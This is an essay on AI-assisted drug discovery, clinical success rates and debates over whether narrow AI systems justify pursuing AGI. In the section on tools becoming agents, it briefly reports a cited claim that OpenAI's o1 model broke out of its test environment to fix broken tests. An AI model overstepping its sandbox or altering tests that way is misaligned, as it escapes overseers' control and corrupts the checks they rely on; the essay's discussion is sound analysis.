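In June 2026 Takeda announced that zasocitinib had beaten Sotyktu, a TYK2 blocker from Bristol Myers Squibb, in a phase 3 trial (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*). Detailed results followed in September. After 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on Sotyktu, according to the trial's principal investigator (Stein Gold, 2026, *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*). In two other phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients on zasocitinib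 had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on a placebo, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

Takeda reports that 62.1% of patients on zasocitinib had an adverse event during the first 16 weeks of its phase 3 studies, compared with 46.9% on a placebo. Serious events affected 3.0% of patients on the drug and less than 1% of those on the placebo. The FDA is giving the application a priority review and should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

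Nimbus's achievement was zasocitinib, a more selective molecule than Sotyktu, the TYK2 drug that the FDA approved in 2022. Nimbus did not need AI to find the target, since it had worked on TYK2 for a decade, BioPharma Dive reports. Stein Gold puts zasocitinib's selectivity for TYK2 over three closely related proteins at more than a million to one, compared with about 87 to one for Sotyktu. Zasocitinib also blocks the immune signal IL-23 for more than 24 hours, while Sotyktu blocks it for just under five.

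### What "AI-discovered" means

Nimbus used physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. The simulations calculate the forces between the atoms of a molecule and its target to estimate how tightly the two will bind. Chemists used such methods long before the current wave of AI. Machine learning helps because the simulations are slow. A company can simulate a few hundred molecules, train a model on the results, and use the model to pick the next few hundred from a much longer list.

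The resulting drug could be called AI-discovered or a product of computational chemistry, depending on whether one stresses the learned model or the simulation. Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry* uses the AI label in its headline. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, but AIAIAI.FYI reports that Peter Tummino, the company's president of research and development, would not call it the "first AI-approved drug".

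There is no agreed definition of an AI-discovered drug. A strict definition would require AI to have found both the target and the molecule, which is true of rentosertib but not of zasocitinib. A looser one would require only substantial help from AI with either. It would probably include zasocitinib, and it would also include GB-0895, an asthma antibody now in two phase 3 trials. Its developer, Generate Biomedicines, says it used AI to optimise the antibody, but the target, TSLP, was already well known. If any use of AI were enough, nearly every new drug would soon qualify.

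None of these definitions establishes how much AI contributed. To find out, a company would have to give two teams of chemists the same target, budget and simulations, give only one team the machine-learning tools, and compare the resulting molecules. Nobody appears to have done this for TYK2. If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March, patients will have a better pill, but the approval will not show that Nimbus needed AI to discover it.

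### Candidates that failed

Verge Genomics used AI to find a drug target for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that destroys motor neurons, the nerve cells that control movement. The target is PIKfyve, an enzyme that cells use in recycling their contents. *Sensitivity of Digital Clinical Biomarker Endpoints to Detect Disease Progression* reports that Verge's PIKfyve blocker, VRG50635, substantially reduced motor neuron death in laboratory tests. The drug was also safe and well tolerated in 80 healthy volunteers, according to Clinical Trials Arena.

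Verge then gave VRG50635 to 50 people with ALS. Fierce Biotech's *Verge Genomics drops sole clinical candidate* reports that the company ended the trial and dropped the drug after it failed a planned analysis of whether it worked. Cadavid, a Verge researcher, reported that the drug had reached the brain and had the expected biological effects there, but that patients' condition showed no sustained change from the eight weeks before treatment. A third of the patients stopped early, and eight had serious treatment-related side effects. The trial had no placebo group, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the molecule largely did what its designers wanted, so it most likely failed because blocking PIKfyve does not help people with ALS.

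Other candidates failed in different ways. DSP-1181, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder that Exscientia designed with Sumitomo, attracted attention in 2020 as the first AI-designed drug in human trials. Sumitomo dropped it after phase 1. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment, BEN-2293, was safe in a phase 2a trial in 2023 but reduced neither itching nor inflammation more than a placebo did. Recursion used AI analysis of cell images to match an existing compound, REC-994, to a disease of blood vessels in the brain, but dropped the drug in 2025 when longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of improvement.

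### Success rates by phase

Individual cases cannot show whether AI improves a drug's odds of success in clinical trials. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024) counted trial results up to the end of 2023 for companies built around AI.

| Phase | Succeeded | Rate | Approximate 95% interval | FDA's rough rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 of 24 | 88% | 69% to 96% | 70% |
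| 2 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 17% to 69% | 33% |

The phase 1 result is encouraging because a result at least this good would happen only about 4% of the time if the true rate were 70%. The phase 2 result is compatible with almost anything from a serious decline in the rate to a doubling. Researchers would need results for about 125 drugs to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 33% to 45%. Bilodeau (2026) likewise reports that AI drugs tend to do better in phase 1 but that the advantage may not last.

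How companies choose which candidates to test could explain some of the phase 1 advantage. A young company that needs a quick success may prefer a drug with a well-understood target, which makes unexpected harm less likely. A fair comparison would match each AI drug with a conventional one for the same disease and a similar target, but the FDA's averages cover all kinds of drugs, including many for harder diseases.

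The loose definition also lets companies apply the label after they know the result. Suppose four of ten AI drugs succeed in phase 2. If companies stop mentioning AI for two of the failures, the published record becomes four out of eight, or 50%. If they also relabel two conventional successes as AI drugs, it becomes six out of ten, or 60%, although no drug has done any better. Researchers could prevent this by fixing a definition and listing every qualifying drug before its first trial.

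### What better pass rates would achieve

Multiplying the pass rates gives a drug's chance of getting through all three phases. With the FDA's figures, and 28% for phase 3, that chance is 0.70 × 0.33 × 0.28, or about 6.5%. The table shows what would happen if AI improved one or two of the rates without changing the others.

| Scenario | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Clear all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
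| FDA's rough rates | 70% | 33% | 28% | 6.5% |
| Better phase 1 | 85% | 33% | 28% | 7.9% |
| Better phase 2 | 70% | 45% | 28% | 8.8% |
| Both | 85% | 45% | 28% | 10.7% |

Raising the phase 1 success rate by 15 points increases the share of drugs that pass all three phases by less than raising the phase 2 rate by 12 points, because the phase 2 rate starts lower and so rises by a larger proportion. Even if every drug passed phase 1, only 9.2% would pass all three.

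A higher phase 1 success rate also sends more drugs into later trials. Of 1,000 drugs that enter trials at the FDA's rates, 700 reach phase 2, 469 fail there, and 65 clear phase 3. With a phase 1 rate of 85%, 850 reach phase 2, 570 fail there, and 79 clear phase 3. The industry gains 14 successful drugs but has about 100 more failures in phase 2, where trials are larger and more expensive. A higher phase 2 success rate adds 23 successes and removes 84 phase 2 failures, though it also sends more drugs into phase 3.

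### Why better molecules may not be enough

A drug can fail in phase 1 because it is toxic or because the body breaks it down too quickly. These are largely properties of the molecule, and chemistry software can help with them. Phase 2 is usually the first real test of whether acting on the target helps patients, and a molecule that targets the wrong protein will fail no matter how well it blocks it.

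Suppose, to use two invented numbers, that 40% of the drugs entering phase 2 have a target that matters in the disease, and that 82.5% of those have a good enough molecule. The pass rate is then 0.40 × 0.825, or 33%. Perfect molecules would raise the rate only to 40%. To reach 45% with the molecules unchanged, companies would have to choose the right target about 55% of the time.

Evidence from genetics supports the importance of choosing the right target. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed when human genetic evidence linked their target to the disease. AI might help find such links, but it needs suitable data from patients. Laboratory experiments can mislead researchers whether or not they use AI. The target PIKfyve, for example, looked promising in cells.

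Zasocitinib is the best counterexample. It acts on the same protein as Sotyktu, TYK2, yet it cleared the skin of more than twice as many patients, probably because it blocks the protein more selectively and for longer. Better molecules can therefore make a large difference once researchers have a good target. They also make failures more informative, because if a drug fully blocks its target and still does nothing, researchers have good reason to abandon that target. But for many diseases, including ALS, chemists have no comparable target to work on.

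### Narrow or general AI

Nearly all of the AI behind these drugs was narrow.

| Drug | What AI did | Kind of AI | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib | Ranked the target and generated the molecule | Mixed | Phase 3 |
| Zasocitinib | Helped assess compounds for a known target | Narrow, with physics simulation | FDA review |
| GB-0895 | Optimised an antibody for a known target | Narrow | Phase 3 |
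| VRG50635 | Found the target | Narrow | Dropped after a trial in ALS |
| DSP-1181 | Helped design the molecule | Narrow | Dropped after phase 1 |
| BEN-2293 | Helped find the target | Narrow | Failed phase 2a |
| REC-994 | Matched an existing compound to a disease | Narrow | Dropped after phase 2 |

Rentosertib counts as mixed because PandaOmics used pre-trained networks and learned from text as well as biological measurements. PandaOmics is still a narrow product, since users can ask it only about targets and diseases. Chemistry42 is narrow by any definition.

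These cases show that companies can take drugs as far as phase 3 with specialised software and without anything close to AGI. They are not evidence that specialised software is better than general-purpose models, because general-purpose models were far weaker when Insilico identified TNIK in 2019 and Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020. Rentosertib took about four years to go from preclinical candidate to published phase 2a results. At that pace, a drug designed with help from a general-purpose model in 2026 would have comparable results in about 2030.

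## Whether valuing narrow systems commits anyone to pursuing AGI

A chemist can value the software that helped to find zasocitinib without wanting AGI. But if good narrow software depends on the pursuit of AGI, or tends to turn into AGI as people improve it, the chemist may have a reason to support that pursuit. People who prefer narrow AI to AGI hold several different views, some much easier to defend than others.

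### Four attitudes to AGI

The most modest view is that work on narrow AI does not need AGI to justify it. Someone who buys X-ray-reading software for a hospital can hold this view whether they hope for AGI, fear it or never think about it.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to AGI as the goal of AI research. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* describes six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse. One is the "goal lottery", in which money, fashion or luck leads researchers to adopt a goal with little scientific or social merit. Another is "generality debt", which builds up when developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off hard decisions. For example, a company might sell a medical assistant without deciding whether it is for sorting patients by urgency or for diagnosing them, and so never test it properly for either.

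Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue many specific goals, involve more people in choosing them, and spread computing power more evenly among them. They do not ask for a ban on AGI research. They concede that a better definition of AGI might avoid the traps, but argue that people usually adopt AGI as a goal because they want one unifying vision for the field, which conflicts with having many goals. This is a good argument against making AGI the only goal, but a field with many goals could still include AGI.

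Goldfeder and colleagues also reject AGI as the goal, but they want an adaptable system that could learn to outperform people at anything people can do. Their position therefore does not support limiting AI to narrow systems like AlphaFold.

A third group would accept AGI eventually but rank it below specialised work for now. Belova and colleagues come closest to this view. They ask whether AGI is worth pursuing now and answer that specialisation is attractive even if AGI remains a long-term goal.

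In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre proposes that governments forbid AGI and superintelligence while companies go on building Tool AI, which people can control. He would allow highly capable but narrow systems, such as the Go program AlphaGo, and many general systems with limited autonomy. The ban would last until developers could guarantee that AGI was safe. It would probably cover the adaptable system that Goldfeder and colleagues hope for, since that system would match or exceed people at nearly everything.

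These views require different evidence. The hospital needs only evidence that its software works. Supporting a ban requires evidence of danger, supporting a ranking requires a comparison of benefits, and rejecting AGI as the field's goal requires evidence about how goals affect research.

### Judging a narrow system by its results

AI-supported breast screening has unusually good evidence of this kind. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard screening or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score, and two radiologists read those with the highest scores while one read the rest. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

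| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers without causing more false alarms. Interim results had also shown that it cut the number of readings by 44%. But only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings, a fall of 12% that could easily be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing too slowly to cause harm, and the trial did not measure whether women lived longer.

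These strengths and weaknesses have nothing to do with AGI. The software cannot hold a conversation, and when it helps find a woman's cancer early, she benefits just as much whatever its makers think about general intelligence.

### Whether AlphaFold needed the pursuit of AGI

Narrow systems might still depend on AGI research in ways that a trial cannot reveal. AlphaFold is the best example, because it was built by DeepMind, a laboratory that openly sought AGI. DeepMind's founders set out in 2010 to "solve intelligence". Google bought the company in 2014 and then covered its losses, which reached about £477 million in 2019.

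AlphaFold's data came from biologists. They had started the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured protein structures, in 1971, and it held about 170,000 structures by the time DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2. They had also collected huge numbers of protein sequences from different species. When two amino acids touch in a folded protein, they often change together as species evolve, so related sequences contain clues to the protein's shape. Researchers had been using those clues for years.

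Biologists had also created a way to check the predictions. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of a contest called CASP have given teams the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, and a score of about 90 is roughly as good as a laboratory measurement.

Some of AlphaFold's methods came from research on language. It uses attention, a method for computing which parts of a network's input bear on one another. Google researchers had built the transformer around attention in 2017 to improve machine translation. DeepMind also hid parts of related protein sequences and trained AlphaFold to fill them in, much as other Google researchers had trained a language model to fill in missing words. These researchers wanted better translation and language understanding, so AlphaFold did not rely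 on the pursuit of AGI for these methods.

The training run was also small. Aguirre puts it at one hundred-thousandth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-4. DeepMind reported using 128 processor cores for about eleven days, which suggests a fraction closer to one in several thousand, but a well-funded university could have run even that.

DeepMind's contribution was still large. Academic groups had the same archive and could read the same papers, yet AlphaFold 2 scored 244 in total under the contest's scoring system, and the next group scored 91. DeepMind could pay a large team to work on one problem for years, and its ambition to build AGI had helped attract the money and the people.

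There is also good evidence that other researchers would have built a comparable system without DeepMind. The first AlphaFold, in 2018, built on neural networks that academics had developed to predict which amino acids touch. David Baker's group at the University of Washington and its collaborators then published a method that outperformed it. In July 2021, less than eight months after AlphaFold 2's success, Baker's group released RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. The group had already heard DeepMind outline its approach, so RoseTTAFold does not show that the group would have found the same design alone. An academic-led project, OpenFold, later trained its own version of AlphaFold 2 from scratch.

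Without DeepMind's aim of building AGI, a system comparable to AlphaFold 2 would probably have arrived some years later. Its earlier arrival is a benefit of pursuing AGI, but does not show that the pursuit was necessary. AGI itself was not necessary, because AlphaFold 2 worked in 2020, when almost nobody thought AGI existed.

Even if building AlphaFold had required pursuing AGI, a biologist who uses AlphaFold today would not have to support further pursuit of AGI, because DeepMind has already published the program and its predictions. If a future system like AlphaFold did require a laboratory that sought AGI, that would be one reason to support such a laboratory, and someone who feared AGI could weigh that reason against the danger.

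### AGI as the best means, or the only point

Another argument is that AGI would serve the same ends better. Someone who values AlphaFold because it may lead to cures should presumably prefer whatever leads to more cures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a billion dollars spent on narrow tools would produce five extra drugs, while the same amount spent on AGI research would have a 10% chance of producing 100. AGI research would then produce ten drugs in expectation, so someone who cared only about the expected number should choose it. If the chance were 3%, the expected number would be three, and the same person should choose narrow tools.

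The commitment therefore depends on the estimates and on what else the person cares about, such as risk. Aguirre accepts that cures would take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost", but he thinks people should wait until AGI is safe. The breast-screening trial shows one limit on how much time AGI could save. The researchers finished enrolling women in December 2022 and then had to wait two years to see which cancers would appear between screenings, and better software would not have shortened that wait.

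Some people value narrow systems only as steps towards AGI. DeepMind's work on Go largely fits this description, since there were already plenty of good Go players. A funder with this attitude would have little reason to pay for breast-screening software unless it taught researchers something about general intelligence. But people can use a system without sharing its funder's motives, just as a hiker can use GPS to find a path without sharing the United States military's reasons for building it.

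### Whether tools turn into agents

Narrow systems might also become harder to distinguish from AGI as people improve them. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern compares tools, which only give answers, with agents, which act. A tool might classify molecules as likely or unlikely drugs and leave doctors to run the trials. Gwern argues that people will replace tools with agents because agents are both faster and better at learning.

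The argument about speed uses Amdahl's law. If a person's part of a process takes a fraction *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. When a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed, so a firm that removes the supervisor can beat one that does not. The human may also become a source of mistakes. In chess contests between teams of people and programs, the people at first chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 teams were increasingly losing because of human errors.

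The argument about learning is that an agent can choose what to learn from. AlphaGo first learned to predict moves in human games. It then played against itself, explored positions not found in those games, and became stronger than any person. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it learns when acting is unhelpful.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more like agents, whether or not their developers want this. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

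Amdahl's law gives much less reason to remove people from drug discovery. If chemists had spent two weeks reviewing the molecule that software proposed for rentosertib, removing them would have shortened the drug's expected eleven-year path to approval by about a third of one per cent. Gwern also concedes that laws and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, and both are common in medicine.

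Many of the actions on Gwern's list happen during training. For instance, a program might choose its next training example or decide how long to work on a hard image. These choices can make a tool more accurate without giving it any power to act in the world.

An agent can be narrow. AlphaGo chose its own moves and taught itself by playing, but it could only play Go. Gwern gives good reasons to expect more autonomous systems in trading and war, but an autonomous trading program is not a step towards AGI unless it also becomes broader.

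Valuing narrow systems might commit someone to pursuing AGI because, as Aguirre observes, pushing hard on autonomy, generality or capability tends to increase the other two. Driving looks like a narrow task, and fairly small systems can do it reasonably well, but making it safe enough requires a lot of knowledge about the world. For example, a driver who sees a ball roll into the road should expect a child to follow. Narrow systems are therefore likely to become broader in jobs where rare and varied events matter. Mammograms and protein sequences are much more uniform, so there is less need to broaden the systems that work on them.

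### General ability from many services

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that nobody needs to build a single general agent to get general abilities. He imagines a growing collection of AI services, each with a limited task, such as translating a document or designing an aircraft part. One service would develop new ones. If a company wanted to translate Korean patents, this service would design, train and test a translator for it. The translator would not need to improve itself or have any aims beyond translating the next document.

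A system with a narrow job, such as translation, might still have broad knowledge. Knowledge of chemistry and law would help it translate patents, and Drexler argues that optimising it for speed and quality would direct all its effort to translation. He agrees with Gwern that competition will push people to hand over tactical decisions, where speed matters, but he sees much less pressure to hand over strategic ones, because the stakes are higher and people have time to evaluate advice.

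The plan would not satisfy someone who wants AI to remain limited overall. Drexler writes that "comprehensive" in his model means much the same as "general" in AGI. The whole collection of services would qualify as AGI under a definition that counts what users can ask a system to do. He finds "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and expects people to build AGI agents unless somebody actively prevents it. Many people want to build such agents, and services that can build AI would make it easier.

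The success of language models has also weakened his argument that packing every ability into one agent would be more complicated than developing separate services. Developers have since obtained translation, programming and medical advice from one model, largely by training it on a great deal of text. They still adapt such models to particular jobs, as he would expect, but they build the general model first.

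Aguirre likes the idea of building broad systems from parts that people can inspect. He admits that this may take more engineering than training one enormous network, and proposes legal limits on computing power to make building from parts the more practical choice. Drexler relies mainly on the lack of a good reason to build AGI agents, but he predicts that people will build them anyway, which suggests that the lack of a good reason won't be enough to stop them.

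### Societies of specialists

Belova and colleagues propose something similar, a "society" made up of their small general model and its specialists. A question about diabetic kidney disease, for example, might go to specialists in diabetes, kidneys, the heart and drugs. The drug specialist might need an assessment of the patient's kidneys before it could identify safe medicines. The system would then check the combined answer against clinical guidelines. Belova and colleagues think that adding specialists would bring such a society ever closer to the breadth of AGI and make a single general model redundant.

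They cite encouraging results in medicine. Researchers used a map of medical facts to generate 24,000 practice problems, each with a worked chain of reasoning, and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on them. The resulting model, QwQ-Med-3, outperformed larger general models on 3,675 questions from 15 areas of medicine. In another experiment, researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on problems that linked up to three facts, and it then solved problems that linked four or five. It beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the hardest questions.

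Those general models are now out of date, and members of the same research group designed the 3,675-question test. Good results from one medical specialist are also weak evidence that dozens could work together. Belova and colleagues list the difficulty of integrating and coordinating the specialists as the main risk. They also declare a financial interest, since they have applied for patents on parts of the method.

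Belova and colleagues' specialist models depend on general-purpose ones. QwQ-Med-3 started as QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model from Alibaba. They count it as an advantage that developers can fine-tune existing general models instead of starting from scratch, and they would use stronger models to help write the practice problems. Their proposal therefore requires someone to train general-purpose models, but not to reach AGI.

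### If general training stopped today

Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that if developers stopped building language models larger than GPT-4, improving and adapting the existing ones would still be "enough to power 20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth".

A stricter version of the experiment helps show how much specialised work depends on general training. Suppose nobody trains a new general-purpose model from today, or improves an old one across many domains. People can still use the existing models, fine-tune them for a single domain, and train specialised models from scratch.

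If training of new general models stopped, breast screening would lose almost nothing, since its software learns from mammograms. Protein structure prediction would lose little, though its developers could no longer borrow new methods from general training, as DeepMind once did from work on language. Specialized models built from general ones, such as MedGemma and Fin-R1, would still exist, but developers would have to build their successors from the general models of 2026. Mathematics would lose the most, because general models now do much of the work that purpose-built provers used to do.

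This dependence has grown. If general training had stopped at the end of 2019, researchers could still have built AlphaFold 2, the breast-screening software and zasocitinib, but not MedGemma or Fin-R1, and Claude could not have directed the design of new proteins. A stop today would leave developers with far better models to adapt, but it would also end a source of improvement that many more of them now use.

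How much would be lost by stopping depends partly on how much a better general model would help specialists. In the earlier example, broad training cost 100 and adapting the resulting model cost 2 per specialist. If the next general model cost another 100 and reduced the cost of adaptation from 2 to 1, it would take 100 specialists to recover the cost of training it. The model would be worth much more if it also made the specialists better, which depends on how much skill transfers from broad training.

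The loss also depends on where people draw the line between specialised and general training. A rule that forbade breadth within biology, such as ESMFold2's training on proteins of every kind, would do far more damage than one that stopped only the training of models like GPT-6. Aguirre's ban on AGI would be milder than either rule. He expects developers under a limit on computing power to spend perhaps half of it on broad pre-training and the rest on a narrower range of skills, so his ban would preserve much of what this experiment takes away.

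Finally, specialists would need continued access to the old general models. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it, but a company can withdraw a model it offers only through its own service. The old models would lack information about discoveries made after their training. Developers could add new research through search tools or fine-tuning, but nobody knows whether that would keep a 2026 model useful to a laboratory in 2040.

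## The argument for putting applied narrow systems first

People who want narrow systems to come first accept that ending general training would have a cost, but they think that pursuing AGI costs and risks more. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Narrow systems can supply most of the benefits people want from AI.
2. More general intelligence would add little soon, because other things limit progress.
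3. Money, talent and computing power spent on AGI are taken from applied work.
4. AGI carries risks that narrow systems mostly lack.
5. So applied narrow systems deserve priority.

Few people need all four premises to accept the argument. A medical charity deciding which research to fund could ignore the risks of AGI. Someone who thinks AGI would probably kill everyone needs little more than the premise about risk.

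### How the argument developed

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gave an early version of the argument in a 2015 book, writing that people could get most conceivable benefits from AI that was expert in a single domain. He called a system domain specific if nobody could switch it to another domain without redesigning it. Deep Blue would never learn to sort mail, however often someone demonstrated it, whereas an average person can learn to cook, drive or look after children. GPT-6 is not domain specific by this test, because a user can move it from tax returns to proteins by typing a different request. Yampolskiy's version therefore leaves open what to do about broad systems that fall short of AGI.

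In 2023 the German writer Karl von Wendt based the argument mainly on risk. He conceded that a self-improving AGI could do things that no network of narrow systems could. But he thought it would very likely destroy humanity's future, because nobody knew how to make such a system pursue goals that people would want. In 2025 Aguirre used a similar argument to propose legislation, adding in Keep The Future Human that people can still build AGI later, once it is safe, but may not get a second chance if they rush.

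In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, the physician Emilia Javorsky (2026) examines medicine, where AI companies make their most attractive promises. She argues that a lack of intelligence is not what holds back cancer treatment, and that spending on artificial superintelligence draws money away from work that would help. She defines superintelligence as AI that substantially exceeds human ability in the vast majority of domains. If such a system would add little to cancer treatment, an AGI that only matched human ability would add even less.

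Both sides have interests in the outcome. Javorsky works for the Future of Life Institute, which published Aguirre's essay. On the other side, Constantin (2026) reports in *Can AI cure cancer?* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his boldest medical prediction in a video for prospective shareholders. He said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, replied that it was impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years.

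### How much narrow systems can supply

Javorsky gave several examples of useful narrow systems in an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, and each relied on existing data that matched its task. Chemists have large libraries of compounds with known effects on people, so a model trained on these can predict whether a new compound is likely to be toxic. Surgeons can use image-reading software to judge whether they have removed a whole tumour, because hospitals have collected pictures of tissue at the edges of tumours. She said small companies and universities were building these tools.

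General models do work that would be hard to divide among narrow tools. In The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (June 2026), Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley, says her doctoral students used to write code to analyse medical data, but now they explain their ideas in plain English and AI does the rest. Having a separate program for each kind of analysis would not replace a general model, because the students keep thinking of new kinds.

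Aguirre can reply that his ban would allow a model like this because it is still a tool, and he expects people to lose "surprisingly little" by stopping short of AGI. This makes the premise about benefits much more plausible, but the revised premise supports stopping at roughly today's general models and using them well, rather than building systems like AlphaFold in place of general models.

What counts as "most" of the benefits also depends on which benefits people have in mind. Narrow systems already help with breast screening and drug design. They may do little for someone who hopes to live to 150, a lifespan Amodei thinks powerful AI could make possible.

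### What limits progress in medicine

Javorsky's main argument is that AI does best in domains with complete rules or plentiful data, and that biology has neither. She writes that simulating one person for a week would take as long as the age of the universe, even with processors covering the Earth. Biologists have to measure what happens instead, and their measurements are often poor. She says that up to 70% of biomedical findings fail to replicate, and that American health records were designed for billing.

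Transformer, an AI news publication, made a similar case in August 2026. AlphaFold could learn from the Protein Data Bank, but there is no comparable dataset for cancer, which is more than 200 diseases. Better analysis cannot recover some of the missing information, because researchers usually have to kill a cell to find out what is in it. A biopsy therefore shows a tumour at one moment, and researchers cannot watch the same cells become resistant to a drug. Robots might speed up laboratory work, but Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that industrial robots still struggle with biology, where people make many small decisions from faint signals.

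Incentives are another limit, and a more intelligent program would not change them. Researchers used AI to discover the antibiotic halicin in 2020, but patients still cannot get it. Doctors hold new antibiotics in reserve so that bacteria do not become resistant to them, so a company can spend a lot on trials and then sell very little.

Some of Javorsky's evidence is weaker. She argues that cancer mortality and the number of new drugs have stayed largely flat even though medical knowledge has, by one estimate, been doubling every 73 days. But that estimate measures the volume of research, not the intelligence of researchers, so it is weak evidence about what far better researchers could do. Outcomes have also improved more than she allows. According to the American Cancer Society, the age-adjusted US cancer death rate fell by about a third between 1991 and 2022. The FDA approved 50 new drugs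 in 2024, roughly twice its yearly average in the 2000s.

### Amodei's case for greater intelligence

Amodei makes the best-known case for the other side in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work on its own for days or weeks, and can be run as millions of copies. He accepts that slow experiments, missing data, the complexity of the body and the rules for trials would all limit it. He and Javorsky disagree about how fixed those limits are.

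Amodei argues that powerful AI would be a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs people and robots in the laboratory, and invents new ways to measure things, as well as analysing data. This is his reply to the usual objection that AI can analyse data but cannot produce better data. He argues that perhaps one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as gene sequencing, new kinds of microscope, and CRISPR gene editing. If AI made such discoveries ten times as often, biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years.

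He has three reasons to think that talent limits the rate of discovery. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, many of the projects were small and poorly funded, and some of the discoveries could have been made much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

The CRISPR example is less convincing than it looks. Researchers at the food company Danisco showed only in 2007 that CRISPR protects bacteria against viruses, and the gene-editing method followed in 2012. Much of the 25 years went into experiments to find out what CRISPR did. Better scientists might have chosen those experiments sooner but could not have skipped them. The same people may also make repeated discoveries partly because success brings them money and good students.

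Still, these objections do not refute Amodei's central point. Javorsky and Transformer show that biology lacks data, and better instruments are how biologists get data. If AI can invent those instruments, today's shortage of data does not prove that more intelligence would be of little use. The evidence that AI can do this is so far indirect. General models have designed proteins and directed specialist programs, but neither is a new way of measuring living things.

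In *F Cancer*, Gary Marcus agrees with most of Javorsky's essay but thinks she underrates the need for better algorithms. He thinks beating cancer will take deeper forms of AI that reason well about chemistry, physics and biology, as well as changes in how companies develop and test drugs. This supports more research on AI but not AGI in particular, since a system could reason deeply about biology without being able to do anything else.

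### Why better drugs might not mean faster trials

Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. More effective drugs can indeed be tested on fewer patients. Suppose half of patients recover without a drug. If the drug raises that to 60%, a trial needs about 385 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the drug raises it to 90%, fewer than about 20 per group are enough. Regulators also move faster when a drug works very well, as they did with the COVID vaccines.

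A smaller trial can take just as long as a larger one. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, the biologist Ruxandra Teslo separates a drug's chance of success from the time it takes to find out. Measuring five-year survival takes five years, however good the drug is. COVID was unusually quick to study because people fall ill within days of exposure. Javorsky adds that the vaccines drew on more than ten years of earlier work.

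Only two drugs for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, remain in late-stage development, even though researchers can already pick good candidates. Experiments on rats predict unusually well which treatments will work in people. By Teslo's figures, 83.7% of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% for all diseases. But fractures are rare and unpredictable, so a phase 3 trial usually follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion. Companies have been unwilling to pay that despite the higher chance of success.

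One solution is to find a quicker measure that reliably predicts the outcome patients care about, such as bone density in place of fractures. AI could help identify such measures, but researchers would still need data from long trials to check them. Teslo says getting bone density accepted took 12 years, mainly because of scattered data, weak funding and a slow regulatory process. Political effort would do more than intelligence to remove those obstacles.

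The premise that more general intelligence would add little is therefore strongest for the next ten years or so, because trials take up most of the time needed to get a drug approved, as with rentosertib. Over several decades the premise is much weaker, because new instruments and quicker measures would have time to change how trials work. Someone can rely on it to argue for postponing AGI by five years, but not by fifty.

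### Whether money would move to applied work

Javorsky expects private investors to spend $540 billion on building superintelligence in 2026. She compares this with the US National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion, which is 1.3% of that amount. She also writes that biotechnology's share of funding is at a 20-year low, though in her interview she said that venture funding for new ideas in biotechnology was at a 10-year low.

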